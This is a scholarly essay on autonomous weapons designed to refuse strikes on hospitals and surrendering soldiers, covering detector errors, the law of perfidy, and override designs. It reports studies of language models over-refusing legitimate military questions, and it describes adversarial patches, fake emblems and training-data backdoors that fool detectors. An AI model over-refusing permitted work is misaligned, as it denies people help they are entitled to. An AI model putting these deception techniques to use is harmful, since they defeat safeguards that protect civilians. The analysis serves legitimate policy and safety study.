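### Marines, night, haze and unfamiliar ground

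The error rates in these calculations apply to particular conditions, and detectors can do far worse when conditions change. In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a detector from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, meant to spot people approaching a squad. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that marines spent six days walking around in front of it to train it to recognise people. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach it unseen, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him.

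Scharre said that the test did not show what detectors could do by 2023, let alone now. The marines were also trying to fool the machine. But people in a war zone may look unusual without trying to. A man crawling out of a collapsed house, or a family sheltering under a plastic sheet, may resemble nothing in the training pictures. A weapon meant to refuse when it detects civilians would then fail to recognize them and attack.

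Detectors can perform poorly even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 80 military videos that the models could not have seen. Some of the footage was snowy or rainy, and trees partly hid some of the people and vehicles. The best model's average precision approached 30%. This is not the share of objects it found, because the score also penalises false detections and badly placed boxes. The task was easier than the one a refusing weapon faces, because the researchers counted both tanks and civilian vans as "vehicle".

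However, those models had learned from civilian pictures, and a military would train its detector on its own pictures. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial, but it may not be enough. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) altered 1,700 drone pictures of soldiers and military equipment to imitate different conditions, and trained a separate model on each version. The model for light haze found only 56% of the objects, even though it had been trained on hazy pictures. The models for greyscale, night vision and thermal images found between 62% and 67%. These figures are only a rough guide, because there was no clear colour version for comparison and recolouring an ordinary photograph cannot reproduce a real heat image.

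Research on driverless cars adds some evidence about real weather. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) uses driving scenes in fog, rain and darkness rather than simulated haze, and reports the least stable results at night. In one night scene, the detector found a nearby vehicle but missed pedestrians and buses around it. In fog, it still found most large, distinctive vehicles. That pattern is dangerous in a weapon, which may find the truck it is aiming at and miss the people beside it.

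Radar works in darkness and through smoke, but neural networks that identify vehicles in radar images can have trouble in unfamiliar places. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested whether a network could tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart. It was right 96.8% of the time in the kinds of scene it had trained on, and 22.8% of the time in new ones. Part of the reason was that it had learned to identify vehicles from the background. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles in familiar scenes, the network still named the right type 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. Showing it only the vehicle in new scenes raised its accuracy only to 30.8%.

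Naming one of 40 vehicle types is much harder than telling an ambulance from a tank, so the 22.8% figure does not predict how often a weapon would confuse the two. Shaya's results on viewing angle may matter more, because a diving missile's viewing angle can change throughout its descent. Accuracy averaged 57% when the angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training images and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

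Shaya also tried a reference library that had images at the right angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when the library lacked that angle for every type. The network mostly mistook them for types the library covered better. A military's library is likely to hold many pictures of enemy vehicles and few of local ambulances, and this result suggests that a network could label an ambulance as the military vehicle it most resembles. The result comes from one preprint by one researcher, and somebody should repeat the test with tanks and ambulances.

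Some of this can be fixed. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, found that detectors trained on aerial pictures of one region often fail in another. They used an image-generating model to adapt detectors to the new region, which improved scores by 4% to 23% over training on the original region alone. This helps if the military knows where it will fight. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* warns that repeated tuning for one region can also make a weapon perform worse elsewhere.

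None of these tests used battle smoke or bombed buildings, so whoever sets a threshold for a burning town has to guess how often the detector will err there. Suppose smoke cuts the share of protected targets it catches from 90% to 55%, and raises the share of unprotected targets it wrongly flags from 5% to 10%. In the town where one target in ten is protected, 5.3% of the targets it does not flag are protected, compared with 1.2% in clear air. Since 5.3% is above the 4.8% threshold, the weapon should refuse every strike there, even on targets the detector does not flag. The commander should send a different weapon or wait for the smoke to clear.

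### Recognising surrender

People often surrender in a few seconds and under fire, which makes surrender harder to recognise than a fixed sign such as a red cross on a roof. Additional Protocol I protects an enemy who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that software cannot recognise an intention. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood replies that it does not have to, because the law requires the person surrendering to make the intention clear. The accepted signals include putting down weapons and raising hands, showing a white flag, and calling out. Aircraft can waggle their wings and ships can lower their flags.

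This answers the objection about reading minds. Wood also claims that machines can reliably recognise raised hands and discarded weapons, and that some systems already do. But a claim of reliability should be supported by an error rate, and the published examples from the Australian trials did not include one.

Real surrenders are also messier than posed ones. A man with a broken arm may raise only one hand, and another may keep his rifle slung on his back because he is afraid to reach for it. One soldier in a trench may wave a shirt while the man next to him goes on shooting, and the law protects only the first. A drone may not pick up a shout over the noise of its rotors. In 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut surrendered to a Ukrainian drone by gesturing at its camera, and the crew dropped him a note telling him to follow it. People were watching the video and had time to work out what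 he meant, whereas software in a missile four seconds from impact would have had only one or two gestures to classify.

Another advantage of a drone that can circle is that it can look again. The threshold for refusing to attack a single rifleman should also be low. If he was not surrendering, the army has lost one chance to kill one soldier, so L is small. The calculation is different for a tank that is still firing at infantry while somebody waves a cloth from the hatch. Any rule that spares people with raised hands will tempt some soldiers to fake surrender, and a low threshold makes this easier.

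Wounded soldiers are harder still to recognise, because they may give no signal at all. The law protects those who "should be recognized" as unable to defend themselves, but a badly wounded man who keeps shooting remains a lawful target. Software would have to tell an unconscious soldier from a sniper lying still. Wood points out that an infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear much more than a pilot, and that the law judges each on the information reasonably available. By that reasoning, a state that fits a weapon with a better camera may take on a duty to recognise more of the wounded, which could make it harder to persuade a ministry to buy one.

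### How often language models refuse legitimate military questions

Language models that help staff plan strikes can make false refusals long before launch, and researchers have measured these refusals. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) asked US Army veterans, one of them with 20 years in the Special Forces, to write 221 questions without help from AI. The questions had to be realistic and common, but also ones that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers put them to 31 public models. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't", and a separate model then sorted the flagged answers into flat refusals, evasions and cases where the tested model lacked the information.

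Flat refusals ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused 95.2% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus 45.1%. Evasions added up to 21.3%. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the questions with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and 83.3% with it on, which should trouble anybody who wants predictable software.

These rates are high partly because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military language models and so benefits if the public ones look unusable.

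A different set of questions produced almost no refusals. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn passages of US military doctrine into 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The researchers then reviewed the questions by hand, partly to keep out violence that might trigger a refusal. A typical question asks what limits an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians. Across 21 models, refusal rates ranged from 0% to 1.7%. The few refusals often involved words such as "engage" or "hostile intent", or questions about neutral states.

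Two models that appear in both studies had very different refusal rates depending on the questions. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions and none of the multiple-choice ones, while DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8% and 1.3%. A single refusal rate is therefore nearly meaningless without the questions used to measure it. Models can also answer and be wrong. On the multiple-choice test, the best models averaged 95.4% across the categories and the weakest 81.1%, even though each question listed the right answer among three options, which a model checking real orders would not have.

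The formula for missiles also helps explain why public chatbots refuse soldiers so often. Their makers serve millions of strangers, some of whom want to build a bomb, and a wrong refusal usually just annoys the user a little. W is large compared with L, so the threshold is low. In a headquarters, nearly everyone who asks about explosives has a legitimate reason, and an unanswered question in the middle of a battle can get people killed, so the threshold should be higher. But an officer there may want to shell a village in revenge. Both studies counted every refusal as a mistake, and neither included an order like his, so a model could score perfectly on both and still help him plan the attack.

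## Faked emblems and civilian disguises

An enemy who learns that a missile turns away from red crosses can cheaply protect a building by painting one on its roof. A tarpaulin that happens to resemble a cross can cause the same error over any building, but an enemy who paints a cross on purpose will put it on a valuable target such as a headquarters.

A more accurate detector does not help against a good copy. Suppose the software flags 90% of genuine red crosses and only 1% of unmarked roofs. If the enemy paints a competent copy on the roof of a headquarters, the software will flag that roof about 90% of the time too, because it looks the same. Raising the threshold would make the missile ignore real and false crosses alike. A copy also causes all missiles running the same software to refuse the target together.

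The more facts a weapon considers, the more an enemy can fake. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), a legal study of countermeasures against military AI, describes a trick that makes software detect dozens of nonexistent civilians, so that an attack appears to cause excessive harm. It could stop Arkin's ethical governor but not a MinAI weapon, which does not count civilians.

### Paint, disguises and patterns

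Misusing an emblem in plain view deceives people as well as machines. In 2008 Colombian soldiers posing as aid workers freed 15 hostages from the FARC guerrillas, and President Álvaro Uribe later admitted that one of the soldiers had worn a red cross. Putting a red cross on the roof of a headquarters is the same trick, and it might also fool a person watching a missile's video.

Fighters can also imitate civilians without using an emblem. In January 2024 Israeli forces disguised as medical staff and civilians entered the Ibn Sina hospital in Jenin, in the West Bank, and killed three Palestinian men whom Israel described as militants. Vehicles can imitate civilians by radio. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (White, Kwik and Velenczei, 2026) describes a hypothetical convoy of unmanned carriers that transmits humanitarian identification codes, moves like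 a medical evacuation and matches entries in a register of protected vehicles. The defenders' software classifies the convoy as medical and does not fire, and minutes later the carriers release armed drones.

Some patterns mislead software but not people. In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a plastic turtle that anyone would recognise, but Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle with around 90% certainty. Kwik suggests that an army could give its soldiers patches or sunglasses that make enemy software label them as civilians or Red Cross staff. Enemy operators watching the video would not notice anything odd.

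Software-only patterns can also hide a real cross so that the missile hits the hospital. The side whose patients are inside might do this because, as Kwik notes, civilian deaths can turn public opinion against whoever fired. Galliott and Scholz reply that the attackers must already have misjudged the building to aim at it, and that this earlier mistake should be the main concern. They are right that the mistake comes first, but a refusing weapon is meant to catch it.

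### What the law forbids

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that belief. The article's examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. White, Kwik and Velenczei note that Israel and the United States, which are not parties to the Protocol, dispute the scope of the harm requirement.

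Article 38 prohibits improper use of the red cross and of the other emblems, signs and signals that the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol provide for. It also prohibits deliberate misuse of a flag of truce. A soldier can breach the article without harming anyone. Perfidious use of the red cross is a war crime if it kills or seriously injures someone.

Article 37 expressly allows ruses, such as camouflage, decoys and false information, as long as they do not exploit trust in legal protection. Kwik therefore concludes that countermeasures against AI are generally lawful. An army may hide a tank from a drone's software just as it may hide one from a pilot. Marking a headquarters with a false cross is unlawful, but the headquarters remains a lawful target for anyone who can establish what it is.

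| Deception | If the weapon only turns away | If the enemy uses the pause to kill or capture |
|---|---|---|
| False red cross or medical radio signal | Breaches Article 38 | Breaches Articles 37 and 38 |
| Fighters in civilian clothes | Breaches neither article | Breaches Article 37 |
| Pattern that only software misreads | Probably breaches neither article | Lawyers disagree about Article 37 |

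A trick that only makes a missile abort is therefore not perfidy under Article 37, because nobody is killed, injured or captured. Kwik uses the legal scholar Sean Watts's term "simple perfidy" for a betrayal of trust that brings a military advantage without any of those results. A painted cross still breaches Article 38. A pattern that no person would recognise as a cross is harder to classify as a use of the emblem, so an army could use such a pattern to turn away a whole salvo and perhaps break neither rule.

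The enemy may not know what label its pattern produces. Kwik, in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), points out that an army cannot look inside its opponent's weapon. It may find that soldiers who wear certain sunglasses survive, but not learn that the software has labelled them as Red Cross staff. A prosecutor would then struggle to prove that the soldiers meant to exploit the legal protection given to Red Cross staff.

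Lawyers also disagree about whether anyone can deceive a machine in the legal sense. In 2024 Kwik preferred to read Article 37 as referring to a human enemy, since a machine has no beliefs and only runs its program. He thought perfidy would be easier to argue if the software mislabelled a target and a human operator cancelled the strike as a result. Two years later he, White and Velenczei took a more functional view, under which software "relies" on a protective signal if the signal makes it hold fire. They worry that the law would otherwise put an army at a disadvantage for building weapons that hold fire when they detect the emblem, because its enemies could freely exploit that restraint.

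The functional reading is better for refusing weapons, because it would make little sense for Article 37 to cover a false cross that deceives a pilot but not one that deceives the camera replacing the pilot. This reading still requires harm to a person, so it would not cover a false cross that only saves a headquarters. The case is less clear if the cross saves a rocket battery that kills soldiers an hour later. A court would have to decide whether the battery's crew killed them by perfidy or in an ordinary attack.

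A missile that turns away from its target can still do harm where it lands. Kwik argues that a party that causes an opponent's weapon to do foreseeable harm may be carrying out an attack, with the same duties to spare civilians as any other attacker. One of his examples is a pattern painted on a roof that makes a drone crash into an apartment building. On that reasoning, an enemy who diverts missiles knowing that they will land in a village could share responsibility for the deaths there. But the army that fired the missiles would still have to check that they work reliably.

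### The dispute over altered stop signs

Much of Galliott and Scholz's confidence that detectors can resist such patterns came from a dispute about stop signs. In 2017 researchers including Kevin Eykholt and Ivan Evtimov altered stop signs in ways that resembled ordinary wear. According to Galliott and Scholz, software classified every altered sign as a 45-mph speed limit sign.

That software was a classifier, which labels a picture already cropped to the sign. A detector must first find the sign in a whole scene, as a missile's seeker would have to find a cross. Another team, led by Jiajun Lu, argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that a car approaching an altered sign would still classify the sign correctly in most video frames.

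In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the first team's pictures and videos (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu's team suspected that close cropping had removed most of the changes in size and angle that a moving camera would record. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a detector failing, not that detectors were immune.

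They showed it themselves two months later in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They printed three altered signs, stuck them to a real stop sign and filmed them from a passing car. Faster R-CNN easily detected the first two but missed the third, which had by far the most extreme pattern. Poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have contributed to the miss.

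The original team then attacked detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) designed their alterations using full access to YOLO. Outdoors, YOLO missed the sign in 72.5% of video frames when a printed poster covered it and in 63.5% when it carried only stickers. Faster R-CNN, which the researchers had not used to design the alterations, missed it in 40.2% and 18.9% of frames, respectively. Devitt and colleagues used Faster R-CNN to detect red crosses, so that result is directly relevant to MinAI.

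Eykholt's team also used stickers on a cupboard and an office wall to make YOLO detect stop signs that did not exist. YOLO detected them in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers called this result preliminary and filmed from within ten feet. But it is the closest experiment to disguising a headquarters so that only a missile's software would mistake it for a hospital.

Galliott and Scholz published in winter 2018, after both of these experiments, but cited only the October 2017 paper, in which the detectors had held up. They found it hard to imagine a "universal defeat" for a detector at real angles, distances and light levels. None of the stop signs achieved that, so the experiments weaken Galliott and Scholz's evidence more than their conclusion.

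Later tests used commercial driving systems. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed to have consistently fooled a commercial car's system on the road. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested a wider range of products. Some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions, but they did not carry over to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems often store a sign's location after detecting it, so hiding the sign for a few frames may have little effect.

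A missile could combine frames too, but the designer then has to choose which deception to resist. Suppose it takes ten frames. A pattern hides a real cross in 63.5% of them, and a different pattern on a headquarters produces a false cross in 25%. If each frame is independent and one detection is enough to abort, the missile spares the hospital 99% of the time, but the headquarters also escapes 94% of the time. If the missile needs six detections, the headquarters escapes only 2% of the time, but the missile spares the hospital only 11% of the time. (Real frames resemble one another, so extra looks would help less than these figures suggest.)

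Eykholt and colleagues found that their alterations failed when poor light, long range or a sharp angle hid the fine detail. A fast missile that first detects a roof from a kilometre away may therefore be fairly hard to fool with a subtle pattern, while a drone hovering close to its target is easier. An enemy would probably do better against the missile with an ordinary painted cross.

### How many false crosses make refusal a bad rule

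Suppose 100 genuine hospitals and clinics in a region carry red crosses and the enemy paints f false ones on lawful targets. A cross picked at random is genuine with probability 100/(100 + f). The 4.8% threshold treats a wrongful strike as 20 times as bad as forgoing a lawful one. Under that threshold, refusal stays justified until f reaches 2,000, by which point the false crosses protect 2,000 lawful targets.

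That figure overstates how robust refusal is, because armies order strikes based on evidence of military activity rather than picking marked buildings at random. They are much more likely to have such evidence about a disguised headquarters than about a working hospital. Suppose there are f fakes for every 100 genuine sites, and the staff mistakenly order strikes on 1% of the genuine sites and correctly order strikes on 80% of the fakes. The chance that a marked building on the target list is genuine is 1/(1 + 0.8f), which falls to 4.8% with only 25 fakes per 100 genuine sites.

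| False crosses in the region | Share of all crosses that are genuine | Share of marked targets on the strike list that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 20% |
| 25 | 80% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 2,000 | 4.8% | 0.06% |

These percentages are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the staff's error rate. If the staff mistakenly target 5% of the genuine sites instead of 1%, refusal stays justified until there are 125 fakes. An army with poor intelligence should therefore tolerate more false refusals than one with good intelligence.

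The formula helps an engineer set a detector, but passing the limit does not make it lawful to bomb marked buildings. A commander still needs good reason to believe that the particular building is a military objective, and thirty false crosses elsewhere in the region are not enough.

### What happens to the real hospitals

A commander whose missiles keep turning away from headquarters painted with fake red crosses will be tempted to set them to expect a red cross everywhere. With 25 fakes, this setting lets the missiles strike 20 lawful targets they would otherwise have refused, but they also strike one genuine hospital. With 100 fakes, they strike 80 such targets and still one hospital. The setting therefore looks better to the commander as the enemy fakes more emblems, although the harm to the hospital's patients is the same.

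The more faithfully an army's systems respect protective signals, the more an enemy gains by faking them, and the stronger the army's reason to make its systems ignore them. White, Kwik and Velenczei call this a compliance paradox. Software makes the problem worse because an enemy can repeat one successful trick against a whole fleet. The enemy has some reason to hold back because its own wounded depend on the same emblem, but that reason is weak if it has few hospitals or cares little about them.

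Plenty of evidence from recent wars shows that attackers fail to respect medical markings. The World Health Organization has verified more than 2,000 attacks on health care in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, though its count does not show how many attackers noticed an emblem. Ukrainian medics have told reporters that they remove red crosses from their vehicles because the marks draw fire.

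In March 2025, Israeli troops killed 15 medical and rescue workers near Rafah in Gaza. The army first said their vehicles had approached suspiciously without headlights or emergency signals. A video from one victim's phone showed marked ambulances with their lights flashing. The army later admitted professional failures and dismissed a deputy commander. A missile that could refuse orders would not have prevented the killings, because the troops were on the ground with ordinary weapons.

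It is harder to establish how often fighters abuse the emblem. Armies regularly accuse their enemies of hiding in hospitals or moving troops in ambulances, but outsiders can seldom check these claims while the fighting continues. The Jenin and Colombian disguises are unusually well documented. They show that professional forces are willing to imitate medical and aid workers, but two cases are too few to estimate f.

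### Galliott and Scholz's replies

Galliott and Scholz expected enemies to fake red crosses and offered several answers. The first is that a MinAI weapon reacts only to unexpected signs. If a reconnaissance aircraft photographs a false cross and the staff establish that the building is a headquarters, they can set the missile to ignore the cross. This works well against a cross painted on a roof, which stays in place. It fails if the enemy unrolls a marked sheet after the last reconnaissance flight, or drapes one over a truck that has moved since then. It also returns the decision to the staff, who may mistake a real hospital for a fake.

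They also suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross and using wide-area surveillance to detect new crosses. This would help, since a cross that appears overnight on a known barracks is suspicious. But a genuine field hospital can also appear overnight, particularly after a battle.

The Red Cross may be unable to confirm whether an emblem is genuine. *Digital Emblems*, a draft technical specification (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), explains that no central authority governs the emblem, and that a state, another party to the conflict or another competent body authorises its use. An army can therefore authorise its own medical units to use it without asking the Red Cross. The Red Cross also depends on the trust of both sides, and would risk losing it by telling one air force which of the other side's crosses were false. If it said nothing about a clinic, that would not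 show whether the clinic's emblem was genuine. Most humanitarian medical organisations use their own logos instead of the emblem, as MSF did at Kunduz.

Their third answer is to log every refusal. If three missiles turn away from the same building, investigators can compare the pictures with other intelligence, and the attackers can plan a lawful second strike if the cross proves false. That strike would come too late if the headquarters staff had moved out within the hour. Over time, the logs would also help estimate the number of fakes. Kwik adds that the weapon's owner may be the only party able to work out what deceived it, and that the nature of the trick can be evidence of intent.

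The last answer, open sharing of data and code, has the most mixed effects. Galliott and Scholz argue that global access would let researchers test detectors under realistic conditions and let poorer countries use them. Openly shared pictures of hospitals in rain, dust and unusual light would probably improve every country's detectors. But publishing the finished detector would let an enemy test tricks against the exact software in the missile. The stop-sign results suggest that such access helps an attacker, since the alterations worked better on the detector the researchers had full access to, although the two detectors also differ in other ways.

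Kwik also warns that an enemy could slip tampered pictures into a system's training data. A detector trained on them may work normally in tests and fail only when it meets a trigger the enemy has chosen. Since an army's weapons are likely to share one model, such a trigger could turn them all away. A sensible compromise would be to share carefully checked pictures and test results but keep the trained detector and some of the test pictures secret, although secrecy would not stop an enemy from painting a false cross on a target.

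Galliott and Scholz also propose international protection for MinAI against countermeasures. A ban on any trick designed to make a weapon falsely detect protected status would cover patterns that only software can read, which the existing rules leave out. It would not stop an enemy who already breaches Article 38 by painting false crosses.

### Emblems that software can verify

A digital signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check, so it is much harder to forge than a painted cross. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* describes the organisation's work since 2020 on a digital emblem that would mark the computer systems of hospitals and aid organisations. The ICRC settled on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem.

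The project is meant to protect servers from hackers and does not mark roofs for missiles to recognize. According to Fainchtein and colleagues, the current plan identifies each protected asset by its internet domain name. A missile's camera cannot read a domain name from a building, and a field hospital in a tent may not have one. According to the draft, protective emblems would benefit from other ways to find them.

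Its requirements are still a good guide for anyone designing a signal for weapons. A military will check an emblem only if it is confident that the target cannot fake it. The check must also be undetectable, or it would warn the target of a coming attack. A missile that only listened for a broadcast would meet that condition. Hospitals must be able to remove the emblem without leaving a trace, because marking themselves can increase their risk of attack.

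Work on digital emblem standards is slow. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, planned to hold a final round of comments on its requirements in November 2025, according to an IETF announcement. The requirements were still a draft in July 2026. The Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) reports that the project's second phase began in Geneva that month. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has scheduled a technical report for January 2028, according to its *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*.

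Whiteflag, the signed-message system that Devitt and colleagues propose, is closer to what a missile needs. Each message would have to contain the hospital's coordinates, because an enemy could otherwise record and replay it from a headquarters. An expiry time would stop the enemy from using the message after the hospital had moved. A missile would also have to treat the lack of a message as uninformative, since a hospital under bombardment may have lost power.

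However, a signature proves only who issued the emblem. Because a party to the conflict can authorise its own medical units, an enemy government could sign a message identifying its own headquarters as a hospital. The signed message would be harder to deny than an emblem painted on a roof, so it would be strong evidence of misuse under Article 38, and other states could stop trusting that government's signatures.

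A signed emblem could also make hospitals without one less safe. Suppose a region has 100 genuine crosses and 100 false ones, and 60 of the genuine sites and two of the fakes begin to broadcast signed messages. Then 97% of the signed sites are genuine, but only 29% of the 138 unsigned sites are, down from half before any site signed. Commanders would have more reason to doubt the crosses on the 40 real hospitals that remain unsigned, which are likely to be the poorest and the newest.

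## Who can override a refusal and who can change its rules

An override can order a weapon to attack after it has refused, or stop one that is ready to fire. Stop commands cause little argument because a mistaken one usually only lets a target escape, although a ship may sink if its captain wrongly cancels its defensive fire. A command to proceed is much harder to design because a commander who is sure that the red cross on a roof is fake may be wrong, and the missile he orders to attack may destroy a hospital.

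### Designs for a command to proceed

The simplest design has no override command. Every false refusal then leaves the target unhit, even if everyone at headquarters knows that the cross is a fake. Under MinAI, programming the missile before launch to expect the cross amounts to overriding the refusal in advance.

The fastest way to override a refusal is single confirmation, in which the weapon reports what it has detected and one officer orders it to proceed. But that officer has usually just ordered the strike and already believes the target is lawful. Two-person consent adds someone who may notice a mistake, and nuclear missile crews have long worked under such a rule.

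Referring a refusal to a higher commander brings in someone who may know more, for instance that enemy troops moved into the clinic last night. But it is slow, and on a busy day one commander would soon have a long queue of refusals to review.

A time limit settles what happens if nobody answers. The weapon waits for, say, 30 seconds and then either aborts or proceeds.

| Design | If communications fail | If four seconds remain |
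|---|---|---|
| No override | The refusal stands | The refusal stands |
| One confirmation | The refusal stands | An officer might press a button but could not check anything |
| Two-person consent | The refusal stands, even if only one of the two loses contact | The refusal almost certainly stands |
| Referral to a higher commander | The refusal stands | The refusal stands |
| Time limit, then abort | The weapon aborts | The weapon aborts |
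| Time limit, then proceed | The weapon attacks without anyone's approval | The weapon attacks before anyone has read the warning, if the limit is that short |

An enemy can exploit either default for a missile that gets no reply from its operator. If the missile aborts, the enemy can protect a target from it by painting a false red cross on the target and jamming the link. If the missile attacks, jamming disables the refusal rule, and a real hospital loses its protection whenever the radio fails.

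The earlier detector refused 67 of 1,000 strikes, 18 rightly and 49 wrongly. Suppose the link is down for 30% of those refusals. A weapon that proceeds anyway would hit five or six protected targets, while one that aborts would lose about 15 lawful strikes. If hitting a protected target counts as 20 times worse than losing a lawful strike, as before, aborting is clearly the better default. For the ship's gun the weights are reversed, so firing may be the right default, provided that the rules for airliners still apply when the link is down.

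The same figures can be used to compare one officer with two. Suppose the link works and an officer overrides 80% of false refusals but also 20% of correct ones. One officer acting alone restores 39 lawful strikes and hits between three and four protected targets. If each of those hits counts as much as 20 lawful strikes, the harm outweighs the gain, and the force would be better off with no override. If two officers must agree and they judge independently, they restore 31 lawful strikes and hit, on average, fewer than one protected target, which makes the override worth having.

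Two officers who must both sign an override in one headquarters look at the same pictures, and the junior one may not want to contradict the senior. If the second always agrees with the first, the second signature adds only delay. A single officer could be enough if he or she wrongly overrode fewer than about 11% of the correct refusals, which might be possible with fresh photographs and time to study them. A missile in its last four seconds allows neither, so an override is mostly useful for checks before launch and for drones that can circle.

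### Arkin's responsibility advisor

The ethical governor has the most detailed design for an override. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes a "responsibility advisor", a program that makes people accept responsibility for the weapon before a mission and again if they override the governor.

Before the mission, the operator enters their name, military identity number and the date of their last training course, which the program verifies over a network. The operator then picks a mission that a commander has already approved. The program displays each obligation to use force in plain English, one at a time, with related news cases and the applicable law, and the operator must accept each one. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to take responsibility for the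 mission.

During the mission, the governor's checks set a value called "permission to fire" to true or false, and an override reverses that value. One operator can withdraw permission instantly from the console, as an emergency stop. But granting permission that the governor has withheld requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, and neither code may originate on the weapon's own platform.

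The operator must also read why the governor blocked the shot. The screen lists each rule that the attack appears to break, with an explanation, any available expert opinion on similar cases and, on request, the law itself. The operator ticks off the rules one by one. The system then notifies higher authorities so they can review the decision. Arkin and colleagues also want it to notify military lawyers and unspecified "International Authorities", which defence ministries are unlikely to welcome. They advise a "two-trigger" arrangement even when a person controls the weapon directly. The first pull produces a warning, and only the second fires.

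The override flips whatever value the governor has set, which is dangerous because the same signal can mean "stop" or "fire". If an operator sends it to stop an attack just as the governor detects a hospital and withdraws permission itself, the signal would restore permission. The two-person rule would prevent this if the software checked it again at that moment, but separate commands for stopping and proceeding would be safer.

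The paper also confuses two reasons for overriding a refusal. It borrows Michael Walzer's idea that a statesman might set aside the law of war in the face of "imminent catastrophe", and it designs the override as a similarly grave step. But most officers who override a refusal will believe that the attack is lawful and the machine is mistaken. The screen should therefore ask what evidence they have that the cross is false, and when that evidence was collected, instead of asking them to accept responsibility for breaking a rule.

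Arkin and colleagues call the override to fire "generally not recommended" and suggest it may be wise to leave it out, so that the only possible error is holding fire. Leaving it out is reasonable for a weapon that operators would often override in a hurry. If an operator and then a superior each spent 15 seconds on each of three rules, they would need a minute and a half.

The evidence for the advisor is thin. The team had only partly implemented it, and in the reported trial an experimenter played an untrained user in two scenarios. One resembled the governor's cemetery scenario, and the program correctly told the user both to fire on enemy targets and not to fire near cultural property. The other was based on video of an American helicopter crew killing a wounded man, and the program displayed the rules on prisoners and the wounded. The trial showed that the screens worked, but later experiments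 would have to test whether reading them changes what people do.

### What the warning proves in court

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking a hospital is a war crime only if the attacker acts with intent and knowledge. An officer who received no warning can plead an honest mistake about what the building was. That plea is much weaker if the weapon reported a red cross and the officer ticked a box acknowledging the report before the missile hit the building.

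An officer who overrides a refusal has been warned, but he does not necessarily know that the refusal is right. At the detector's middle setting only 27% of refusals are right, so an officer who has just watched soldiers carry mortars into the building may reasonably conclude that the detector is wrong. If he has only the original order to go on, the override suggests that he did not care whether the refusal was right. Courts differ on whether such recklessness is enough to convict. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it as a basis for convicting people who attacked civilians, while judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read their statute more strictly. The United States does not belong to that court, but its own military law also punishes unlawful killing.

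Under the Rendulic rule, the weapon's warning becomes part of the information on which judges assess the commander's decision.

Superiors also have reason to monitor overrides, because a commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Automatic notices make it hard to claim he didn't know. Suppose a battery overrides 40 refusals in a week and its general opens none of the notices. If several of the targets turn out to have been clinics, a prosecutor can argue that the general could have found out after the first.

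However, a log of clicks doesn't show whether anyone understood the warning. If officers tick the same boxes 50 times a day, their lawyers will argue that the clicks prove very little, and research on how people respond to alarms lends some support to that argument.

### Warnings that people ignore and machines that people believe

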